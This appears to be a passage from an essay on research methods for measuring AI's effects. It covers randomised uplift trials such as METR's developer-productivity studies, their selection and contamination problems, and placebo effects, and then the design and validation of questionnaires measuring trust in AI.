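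The mix of skill also changes over time. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift today but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use the tools. Another interviewee complained that people confuse users' current ability to do a task with AI with how well they will use a released model after a few years to improve. Safety decisions often depend on that later ability, which a trial run before release does not measure.

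Interviewees suggested that researchers screen recruits for AI skill, balance it between groups during assignment, or adjust for it in the analysis. They also suggested training all participants first, which makes them more like future users, although an hour of training is a poor substitute for a year of practice.

### Developers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI and programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to established software projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long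 each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task.

Because the researchers randomised tasks and not people, each developer worked under both conditions, and differences in ability between developers largely cancelled out. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI. The developers usually recorded their screens, which let the researchers check whether they followed the rules.

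The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The trial estimated S at +19% over 246 tasks, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At +19%, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

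Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear evidence on the other nine. They also warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The developers knew their code unusually well, so AI had less to add, and only 44% had used Cursor before, although the researchers gave them some training. The gap between how fast the developers thought they were and their measured speed is probably the more durable finding, because it casts doubt on every study that relies only on people's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them.

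METR began a larger follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026 and explained why METR did not trust them.

| | First trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
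| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning developers: −18% (−38% to +9%). New developers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The change in the table from 19% slower to 18% faster in under a year is hard to interpret, because both follow-up intervals include zero and the developers had become choosier about what they would do without AI. METR (2026) reports that more of them were unwilling to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." The cut in pay probably made this worse, though METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the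 main cause.

If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will understate the average saving. Suppose every task takes 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts half of the tasks to 90 minutes and the other half to 40. The average saving over all tasks is 35%. If developers withhold every task in the second half, the trial will report a saving of 10%. If they withhold only half of those tasks, AI saves 10% on two-thirds of the remaining tasks and 60% on one-third, so the trial will report about 27%.

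In both cases the random assignment works, and the estimate is right for the tasks that developers submitted but wrong for their work as a whole. Recruiting more developers would not fix this if the new ones held back the same kinds of task.

This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, since developers there misjudged even the direction of the effect. If their guesses were no better than chance, the withheld tasks would be no different from the rest and the bias would disappear. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the follow-up data, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the others. Developers therefore seem to have some ability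 to predict where AI will help. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying several, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data. That raised the estimated speedup to about 20%. TFD offers this figure as a way to gauge how large the problem could be, not as a best guess. The figure may still be too low, because it assumes that the missing tasks resemble tasks in the sample. A job that falls from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than TFD could estimate from the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

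Random assignment also cannot prevent unequal dropout after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour by hand and half take five, and AI halves the time for each. The true averages are 3 hours without AI and 1.5 with it. If developers abandon every long task that they have to do by hand, the average without AI falls to one hour, and AI appears to make tasks take 50% longer. Adjusting for each task's forecast length, as in the first trial, would correct much of this error, but not the part that comes from developers abandoning tasks that turned out longer than forecast.

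METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems fair, but the follow-up data add little support for it. Much of the evidence comes from conversations with developers, and the first trial showed that developers' impressions can differ greatly from their measured times.

### Ways round the refusal

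These results describe tools now at least a year old, and METR has since tried several methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff spent gave time-savings factors between about 1.5 and 13.

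METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound because people give AI the tasks it is good at, so the transcripts overrepresent the kind of work that developers kept out of the trial. In the invented example, the transcripts might contain mostly the tasks with a 60% saving. Some of the work would also never have been done without AI. Such work made up about 47% of one staff member's estimated hours in a small hand-checked sample.

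Surveys also avoid the refusal problem, but respondents' beliefs may again differ from measured effects. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though METR also considers it possible that the trial had made them too pessimistic.

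Economists can sometimes study a tool's effects without asking anyone to agree to work without it, by comparing companies that adopted it at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that took up coding assistants and agents at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less, partly because agents' code took longer to review. This method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, an assumption that random assignment would not require.

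METR also returned to randomisation in the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned every participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. This design removes both main causes of the earlier selection, because participants don't have to work without AI and don't choose their task. However, it measures only the gain over an older model, not over working without AI. The result from one task is also weak evidence about the range of work that researchers do.

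As working without AI becomes more unpleasant and expensive, trials with an AI-free control group will probably become rarer, at least for long tasks and skilled workers. Organisations that need an estimate may then have to rely on evidence that outsiders cannot check. METR had extensive access to Anthropic when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

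### When the control group uses AI anyway

People in a drug trial's control group usually can't buy the experimental drug, but people in a chatbot trial's control group can open a chatbot on their phones. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues made this comparison and expected cheating to be a particular problem when the control group is allowed to use the internet. Strong incentives, such as a prize for the best plan, make participants behave more like motivated attackers but also give the control group more reason to cheat.

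Such contamination shrinks the difference between the groups. Suppose the average score without an AI is 50, and using one adds 10 points to anyone's score. In the AI group, 90% of people use it, so the group's average is 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 59. In the control group, 20% use it despite the rules, so the group's average is 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 52. The groups differ by 7 points, although using the AI raises a person's score by 10.

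The correction is to divide the difference in scores by the difference in use:

7 / (0.9 − 0.2) = 10

This works only if the lottery affects scores solely through use of the AI. If people in the control group try less hard because they resent their assignment, their lower scores will look like an effect of the AI. Use must also be roughly all or nothing, since someone who asks one question doesn't receive the same treatment as someone who works with the AI all day. And there must be nobody who would use the AI if assigned to the control group but not if assigned to the AI group.

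If the effect differs between people, the result also needs a narrower description. In the example, 20% of people use AI whatever their group, 10% never do, and the remaining 70% follow their assignment. The first 30% behave the same way in both groups, so they contribute nothing to the difference. The corrected 10 points are therefore the average effect among the 70% who follow their assignment, called the complier average causal effect. If the 20% who always use AI are skilled users who gain 30 points each, the average gain among everyone who uses AI when offered it is (0.2 × 30 + 0.7 × 10) / 0.9, or about 14 points, but the correction would still give 10. This could matter a good deal in a misuse trial, because the people who will not give up their AI may be the most capable with it.

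The calculation also depends on participants reporting their AI use honestly. If only half of the control participants who used AI admit it, the researchers will estimate control-group use at 10% and divide 7 by 0.8, which gives 8.75. The correction also cannot restore lost precision. If the 7-point difference has an interval from 1 to 13, the corrected interval runs from about 1.4 to 18.6.

Paskov and colleagues collected several ways to prevent or detect contamination. Researchers can block AI sites on the network, lend participants restricted laptops, or test the two groups at different times so that they do not meet. After the study, they can offer an amnesty, asking participants whether they used AI and promising that they will not be penalised for an honest answer. Each method can miss some contamination. A network block does not affect phones using mobile data, and usage logs cover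 only the accounts that researchers can see. An amnesty can reveal AI use that blocks and logs miss, but it depends on participants believing the promise, so paying them before asking would probably help.

Some interviewees also suggested removing rule-breakers from the data, but this can bias the comparison. Suppose the 20% of the control group who cheat would have scored 40 without AI, while everyone else would have scored 60. If the AI group has the same mix of people, both groups would average 56 without AI. Removing the cheats leaves a control group that averages 60, but the equally weak people in the AI group stay because they broke no rule. The comparison then understates the AI's benefit by 4 points. It is usually better to keep everyone in their assigned group, report the 7-point difference, and present the corrected figure beside it with its assumptions.

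Sometimes the difference between groups is more useful without correcting for AI use in the control group. If a school wants to know what will happen if it pays for a chatbot, and its pupils already use free ones at home, some AI use in the control group is normal life. In a safety trial, the same AI use is dangerous because it makes the uplift look smaller than it is, and a developer would take a small uplift as a reason to release the model.

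### Believing that an AI is helping

In drug trials, the control group can be given a pill that looks the same as the drug, so participants don't know which group they are in. This is rarely possible with a chatbot, because participants can see whether they are talking to one. A difference in results between the groups may therefore partly reflect participants' beliefs about AI, which is called an expectancy effect. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing which participants had AI, as Paskov's interviewees recommended, but this does not change the participants' expectations.

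Researchers can isolate those expectations by promising people an AI that doesn't exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles online. In the first experiment, with 369 participants, they told a third that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty. They told another third that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and the rest that they would get no help. In fact nobody got help, and the puzzles were equally difficult for everyone. Both promises of adjusted difficulty raised people's expectations, but error rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

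In the second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with the supposed webcam AI and without it. They rated their own performance higher with the AI, even after finishing, but their error rates again did not differ significantly. Kosch and colleagues also found that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. That correlation doesn't show that high expectations improve performance, since people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect to do well.

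A later experiment with a sham AI, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), described the system in negative terms. Participants still expected it to help them and thought afterwards that it had, which suggests that researchers cannot remove the effect just by playing down the AI in their instructions. In a statistical model of their decisions, participants also appeared to gather information faster and change their style of responding. If that is right, beliefs about AI can alter behaviour as well as self-ratings.

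The newest test, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), found much less of an effect. In it, 28 students each made 675 clicks on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one condition the researchers described the mouse truthfully. In another they said that predictive AI was correcting the cursor's path, and in a third that an AI was steering with the help of a sensor under the student's left hand. They also staged a small setup error to make the story convincing. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but afterwards they reported no difference in workload or usability, and their speed and accuracy did not change.

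With 28 people, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects. Clicking on targets is also a practised movement, which expectations may do little to change. A person writing an essay with a chatbot can decide to try harder, stop early or ask for another draft, and expectations could influence all of those choices.

Other experiments that von Felten and colleagues review had varied results. Players found a game more immersive when told that AI was involved, but readers preferred stories that they believed a human had written. In one study, people reacted faster with a sham AI. In another, by Leffrang and Mueller, calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not whether they took its advice. There is fairly consistent evidence that an AI label changes what people expect, mixed evidence that it changes how they rate the experience afterwards, and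 still weaker evidence that it changes measured performance. Expectancy effects are therefore a greater risk for trials that rely on self-ratings than for trials that count correct answers or measure time. The first METR trial fits this pattern, since its developers worked more slowly with a real AI but still felt faster.

Kosch and colleagues regard expectations as a confound and want researchers to use placebo controls, which compare a new system with a sham version that people believe in equally. They searched the literature on human-computer interaction and found only four studies that had used such controls. Sham versions suit systems that work in the background, such as software that adjusts a puzzle's difficulty, but not chatbots, because participants would soon notice that the answers were useless. Researchers can more easily hide which of two real models a participant has, provided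 that both use the same interface.

Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed raised the opposite possibility, that expectations are part of how people use AI. Suppose an AI raises scores by 10 points, 7 through its answers and 3 because people work harder when they think they have a powerful tool. A company comparing two models needs to know the 7-point effect. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs the 10-point effect, because its staff will also know they are using AI, although the extra 3 points may fade as the novelty wears off. A regulator worried about misuse should usually want the 10-point effect too, because attackers would know they were using AI, and part of the danger is that it makes amateurs confident enough to attempt something they would otherwise have abandoned.

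That argument is persuasive for the AI group but does not extend to the control group. People who hoped for an AI but were assigned to work without one may feel cheated and do less than they would have if nobody had mentioned AI. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who has never had the tool feels no such loss, so the control group's disappointment makes the AI look better than it is, whichever view of expectations one takes. Researchers can check for this disappointment easily by asking everyone, after assignment but before the task, how well they expect to do, and comparing the control group's answers with those of similar people who never heard that an AI was on offer.

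## Measuring trust with questionnaires

By trust in an AI, most researchers mean something close to expecting it to help. They cannot observe trust directly, so they usually ask people to rate statements such as "I can trust the system" from 1 to 7, and report the average as the amount of trust. Even a precise average can mislead, because the statements may measure something other than trust, and people who have used an AI may understand them differently from people who have not.

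### What researchers mean by trust

The most influential definition of trust comes from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman on trust between people in organisations. They defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions because you expect that person to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. This willingness depends on how you judge the person's ability, benevolence and integrity. In 2004 Lee and See adapted the idea to machines, defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable.

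A willingness is closer to action than an expectation is, so the two definitions call for different questionnaire statements. "I would let the AI do this without checking" fits the 1995 definition, while "The AI is dependable" fits the later one better. Many researchers never say which they mean. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers and found that only 22 defined trust, using 11 different definitions. All 11 treated trust as an attitude, but only three mentioned vulnerability.

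Trust is easy to confuse with trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, confidence, liking and reliance. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to check a lease before she signs it. The chatbot's trustworthiness depends on its actual qualities, such as how often it spots an unlawful clause. Even if it is excellent at this, she may not trust it because a friend told her that chatbots make things up. Perceived trustworthiness is her own judgement of its qualities. She may think it competent and honest but still be unwilling to risk her deposit on its advice. If she only asks it to tidy up the layout of the lease, she has nothing to lose, and Vereschak and colleagues would call her attitude confidence. She may like the chatbot for its jokes without believing what it says about tenancy law. She may also rely on its advice without trusting it, because the landlord wants an answer tonight and she cannot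 afford a lawyer.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for the qualities a system has and for the qualities its users think it has. Questionnaires also often mix items about perceived trustworthiness, such as "The system is reliable", with items about trust, such as "I can trust the system", and researchers commonly average the responses.

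### Trust with nothing at stake

If trust requires vulnerability, a crowd worker who decides whether to accept an AI's recommendation about a stranger's loan, and gets the same fee whatever happens, may have no occasion to trust the AI. Her ratings afterwards may fairly report how accurate she thought it was, but calling that trust mislabels the result.

Vereschak and colleagues found 12 studies with no element of vulnerability. Among the 65 quantitative studies they examined, only 20 gave participants' decisions real consequences, such as a bonus for good decisions or a few seconds' wait after a bad one. Imaginary consequences, such as a virtual car crash, appeared in 48 of the 65, a few of which also used real ones. It is unclear whether imaginary consequences make anyone feel vulnerable. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of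 7.

The objection can be taken too far, because people hold attitudes towards things that are not currently threatening them. A healthy person can say whether she would trust her local hospital, for example. A questionnaire can measure an attitude like this if it formed elsewhere, when something was at stake. It's much less clear that people form such an attitude towards a fictional loan adviser they have used for ten minutes. Researchers can at least pay participants for good decisions, deduct money for bad ones, and ask how risky the task felt.

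### How researchers build and check a scale

Researchers usually write far more statements than they need, ask a large sample to rate them, and use factor analysis to see which ratings rise and fall together. The method assumes that a few unobserved attributes, called factors, lie behind the ratings. If trust is the only factor, a person's rating of statement *i* is:

rating = τᵢ + λᵢ × trust + error

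The intercept, τᵢ, is the rating expected from someone whose trust is zero on the factor's scale. Researchers often set zero at the average level of trust. The loading, λᵢ, is how much the expected rating rises with each unit of trust. If "The AI is dependable" has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 1.2, a person whose trust is one unit above average should rate it about 5.2. Researchers drop statements with low loadings because people's ratings of them depend little on trust.

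In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the ratings to estimate how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify the factors in advance and test how well a model with those factors reproduces the pattern of ratings, ideally in a new sample.

They also check internal consistency, which is whether the statements in a scale agree with each other. The usual figure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r*, and equal variances, it is:

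α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A scale can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing, though many papers treat a high alpha as proof that it measures only one. For example, a scale might have 12 statements in two sets of six, where each statement correlates 0.7 with the others in its set and 0.2 with those in the other set. The average correlation is 0.43, so alpha is 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent, although the scale plainly measures two things.

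Another check is whether scores respond to a known difference. If people see one system that works and another that fails, they should rate the working one higher on a trust scale. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the scale measures trust, because ratings of quality or liking would differ in the same way.

### Twelve statements written for automation

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust scale. They studied which words people connected with trust in machines, found two clusters of words, and drew 12 statements from them. Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". In their data, the correlations between ratings of trust and distrust were between −0.95 and −0.96, so they concluded that the two are opposite ends of a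 single dimension. Many later researchers have therefore reversed the negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averaged all 12.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the scale works for AI. The study recruited 1,500 Americans online and kept 1,485 after removing careless or ineligible participants. Each person watched two of four short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system worked well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one made errors such as saying the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants rated the 12 statements, with "AI" in place of "system".

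The scale passed the known-difference test easily:

| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Perceived risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Car, apparent near miss | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

Scharowski and colleagues use Lee and See's definition of trust, which includes vulnerability. In their study, trust scores were highest for the video that viewers considered least risky. These viewers saw almost no risk and were only watching someone else's conversation, so their ratings of the good chatbot may be closer to confidence than to trust.

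Scharowski and colleagues compared a model with one factor, running from distrust to trust, to a model with separate factors for the positive and negative statements. They judged fit by CFI, SRMR and RMSEA, and the one-factor model did much worse. CFI compares a model's fit with that of a model in which the statements are uncorrelated. SRMR is the typical gap between the actual correlations and those the model predicts. RMSEA measures misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity.

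| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The one-factor model failed on every fit measure. The two-factor model fit clearly better, but its RMSEA was still poor, so it does not fully describe the ratings either. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the correlation reported in 2000. Both parts of the scale were internally consistent (alpha was 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements).

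### A second attitude or a habit of answering

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are probably distinct, and they cite a tradition in psychology that links trust to hope and calm, and distrust to fear and suspicion. They also acknowledge that the wording of the questionnaire could explain the result, because all the trust statements are positive, all the distrust statements are negative, and mixing positive and negative statements can create a second factor by itself.

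Suppose trust is a single attitude, but people also differ in how readily they give high ratings to any statement. Someone who tends to give high ratings will mark both "dependable" and "deceptive" a little higher than someone with the same attitude who doesn't. If the variance of this habit is one-fifth of the variance of trust, and there is no other error, the trust and distrust scores will correlate at (0.2 − 1) / (0.2 + 1), or −0.67. A single attitude can therefore produce a correlation very close to −0.70.

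The same habit could explain what Scharowski and colleagues present as further evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Positive feelings correlated 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings correlated 0.46 with distrust but only −0.32 with trust. Scharowski and colleagues argue that if trust and distrust were opposites, the two correlations in each pair would differ only in sign. But people with this habit also give high ratings to their own feelings, good and bad. This raises all four correlations, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker, as in the data. The habit may not be the cause, but the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

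A better test would separate wording from content. Researchers could add reverse-worded statements, so that people would express trust by rejecting "I would hesitate to depend on this AI", for example, and distrust by rejecting "I have no need to guard against this AI". If the factors still divided by positive and negative wording, the second factor would be an artefact of the wording.

The dispute affects how to score the scale. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the trust and distrust statements separately and never to combine them. A combined score can hide differences between people. A newcomer who rates every statement 2 scores 3.7 overall after the distrust ratings are reversed. An experienced user who rates the trust statements 5 and the distrust statements 6 scores 3.8, although she has strong views and the newcomer has hardly any. However, if the second factor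 comes from a tendency to give high ratings whatever the statement, the combined score is the better measure, because the tendency raises the trust ratings and lowers the reversed distrust ratings, and these effects mostly cancel out. Until someone settles this, researchers should report both separate scores and the combined one, which requires no extra data.

### Three statements instead of twelve

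Twelve statements are too many to ask people to rate after every decision, so McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) produced a short form in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read a short story in which they used an AI, such as an assistant that had recommended either a good phone plan or one with poor reception. McGrath and colleagues kept the three statements that correlated most strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's stated intention to follow the AI. These cover how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it.

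Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, compared the short form with the full scale. When the AI's performance differed between the stories, the gap in trust scores between the good and bad AI was 2.1 standard deviations on the short form and 1.6 on the full scale. When the AI's integrity differed, the gaps were 1.9 and 1.8. The short form is therefore at least as sensitive to these differences as the full scale, and is a sensible choice for tracking how trust changes over time.

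The short form's omissions are harder to assess. None of its three statements mentions honesty or harm. McGrath and colleagues argue that it still detects failures of integrity, but the dishonest assistant in their study promoted sponsored phone plans and left the user with one that cost more than necessary, so people could have rated it lower for bad advice alone. The short form also has an alpha of 0.97, which implies that its statements correlate about 0.92 with each other, so using all three is close to asking one question three times. And because all three are positively worded, nothing offsets a habit of giving high ratings.

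McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in the full scale, and they accept that the reversed statements may have produced them. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they still defend a single overall score because its internal consistency is so high. High internal consistency is weak support for a single score, as the example of the two sets of six statements shows. They also found one poor statement, "I am familiar with the system", which correlated only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total score. This makes sense, since people can be very familiar with a system they consider useless.

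### Scales for AI that talks back

People can form relationships with chatbots that they don't form with an autopilot, and researchers have begun to write trust scales that account for this. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 questionnaire studies, distinguishing cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of competence, from affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds. They suggest choosing a measure partly by how human-like the system is.

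Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a 22-statement scale using surveys in China and the United States, with 1,546 people in the exploratory stage and 1,426 in the confirmatory stage. They found four factors, which they named affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.956 and an RMSEA of 0.055.

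Good fit does not show that the factors are named correctly. The affective trust statements include "AI is my close friend" and "I like using AI for chatting to relax". A lonely person could agree with both while knowing that the chatbot often gets facts wrong, so these statements seem to measure attachment or liking. Four of the five perceived risk statements come almost word for word from the negative half of the 2000 scale. What Scharowski and colleagues call distrust is therefore mostly what Sun and colleagues call perceived risk. Once again, all the negative statements ended up in one factor.

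*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) proposed ten statements for measuring trust and tested them on 934 people. The statements fall into three groups, covering capability, care and warmth, and transparency. In the confirmatory half of the sample, three factors fitted better than one, with a CFI of 0.967 against 0.767. The transparency group includes statements such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". Someone who completely distrusts chatbots could strongly agree with that, while someone who fully trusts them might not. When Lai and colleagues analysed the three groups together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often. Yet transparency makes up a third of the overall trust score, so a person who scores 2 on capability, 2 on care and warmth, and 5 on transparency gets the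 same overall score as someone who scores 3 on all three.

*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents a different answer format, a semantic differential scale, on which people mark a point between two opposite words. People can't agree with both words, so a tendency to rate generously affects the scores less. But the format treats trust and distrust as opposites, so it can't detect both in the same person.

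### What researchers do in practice

A well-tested scale helps only if researchers use it as it was tested. Among the papers that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed, 32 used questionnaires with several statements. These papers used 21 different questionnaires, six of which had no stated source. Nineteen of the papers reworded or dropped statements in an existing questionnaire. Eight of those 19 did not say what they had changed, and none checked whether the new version still worked. Only 14 of 34 papers reported any statistics on the quality of the measure. A further 24 studies used a single question, such as how much people trusted the system's predictions.

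Reviews since then give little sign of a common standard. Ueno, Sawa and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that most work offered little theory or methodological detail. Scharowski and colleagues quote the review's estimates that 89% of publications measure trust with questionnaires but only 6% measure distrust. Banczyk and Dibbern (2026), in *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, reviewed 57 studies and concluded that the field still lacked an integrated view of what trust in AI is. A typical recent paper, *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition*, notes that no universally accepted scale exists and assembles a new one from parts of earlier scales.

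Replacing "system" with "AI" in a questionnaire probably won't create a false difference between groups that see the same wording. A single question can also be adequate for a rough comparison, although it has more random error and its internal consistency can't be calculated. Differences in measurement are a more serious problem when comparing trials. If one team finds that explanations raise trust and another finds that they don't, the results may differ because of the explanations, the AI or because the first team asked about competence and the second about warmth.

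### When the two groups read the statements differently

Average trust scores are comparable between groups only if people with the same level of trust give the same ratings whichever group they are in, a property called measurement invariance. Identical questionnaires and random assignment do not guarantee this, because using the AI may change how people understand the statements.

The familiarity statement in the 2000 scale is an example. Suppose that a month of using an AI raises people's rating of "I am familiar with the system" from 2 to 6 and changes nothing else. The average of the seven trust statements rises by 4/7, or about 0.6 points, and the researchers will report that use builds trust.

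Changes of meaning are harder to notice. In a hypothetical trial, 300 people use an AI assistant for a month and another 300 only watch a short demonstration. Everyone then rates four statements: the AI is dependable, the AI is reliable, I am confident in the AI, and I can trust the AI. The demonstration group takes "reliable" to mean that the assistant is always available. The users know that it never crashes but sometimes invents facts, and they take "reliable" to mean "correct". The two groups trust the AI equally, and both rate the other three statements 5 on average, but the users rate "reliable" 3.4 on average and the demonstration group rates it 5. Across all four statements, the users average 4.6 and the demonstration group 5.0, so the researchers wrongly conclude that using the AI reduces trust.

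To check, researchers fit the factor model to both groups at once and require more and more of it to be equal. If an added requirement makes the fit clearly worse, that part of the scale works differently in the two groups. Sun and colleagues followed a common rule, under which CFI may fall by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA may rise by no more than 0.015 at each step. With invented CFI figures for the example, the test could go like this:

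| Step | What must be equal in both groups | CFI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the statements in each | 0.985 | Acceptable |
| Metric | Also the loadings | 0.983 | Falls by 0.002, passes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | 0.951 | Falls by 0.032, fails |
| Partial scalar | All intercepts except that of "reliable" | 0.981 | Falls by 0.002 from the metric step, passes |

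If the metric step had failed, a one-unit rise in trust would have changed the ratings by different amounts in each group, and comparing the averages would have made little sense. Here only the intercept of one statement differs. The researchers can let it vary, compare trust using the other three statements, and find no difference between the groups. They should also report that the intercept differs, since people have evidently learned something from a month's use about what the assistant can be relied on to do.

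Sun and colleagues tested whether their own scale measures trust in the same way across groups. It did for men and women. Between China and the United States, the loadings were equivalent but some of the intercepts differed, so an average score of 4 may not represent the same amount of trust in both countries.

The test cannot distinguish a fall in trust from people becoming stricter about all four statements by a similar amount after using the AI. It also needs far more people than most trials have. Sun and colleagues had about 700 participants in each country, whereas the median study in the survey by Vereschak and colleagues had 48. A small team could instead ask a few people from each group to explain what they thought each statement meant. It could also replace vague statements with narrower ones, such as "The assistant's factual answers are usually correct", which leave less room for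 interpretation.

### Whether one number means anything

Even a perfectly invariant scale would leave some doubts. Vereschak and colleagues question whether people can meaningfully put a number on their trust, and point out that nobody knows whether a 3 or a 4 would be the appropriate amount. In 68 interviews that Lai and colleagues held at a Chinese high school, people rarely spoke of trust in AI as one overall judgement, which lends some support to the first doubt. One participant trusted it for practical help with work but not for news, and another used its drafts for minor tasks but checked specialised answers against academic sources. An overall rating from either of them would depend on which task came to mind.

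This also offers another way to understand people who seem to trust and distrust an AI at once. Scharowski and colleagues describe someone who happily uses a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. They suggest that this person may both trust and distrust the chatbot, but the person could instead have high trust in one of its abilities and low trust in another. If researchers asked about each task separately, they might not need to treat distrust as a second attitude to explain this behaviour.

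Researchers can compare trust scores between the groups in a trial even if a single score means nothing on its own. If researchers ask both groups about the same AI doing the same task, and the groups understand the statements in the same way, a one-point difference is evidence that the treatment changed people's attitude. McGrath and colleagues' scores moved in the expected direction for every AI application they tried. Researchers can use such differences to compare, for example, two designs of an explanation. To decide whether either group trusts the AI too much, they also have to compare people's trust with how often the AI is right.

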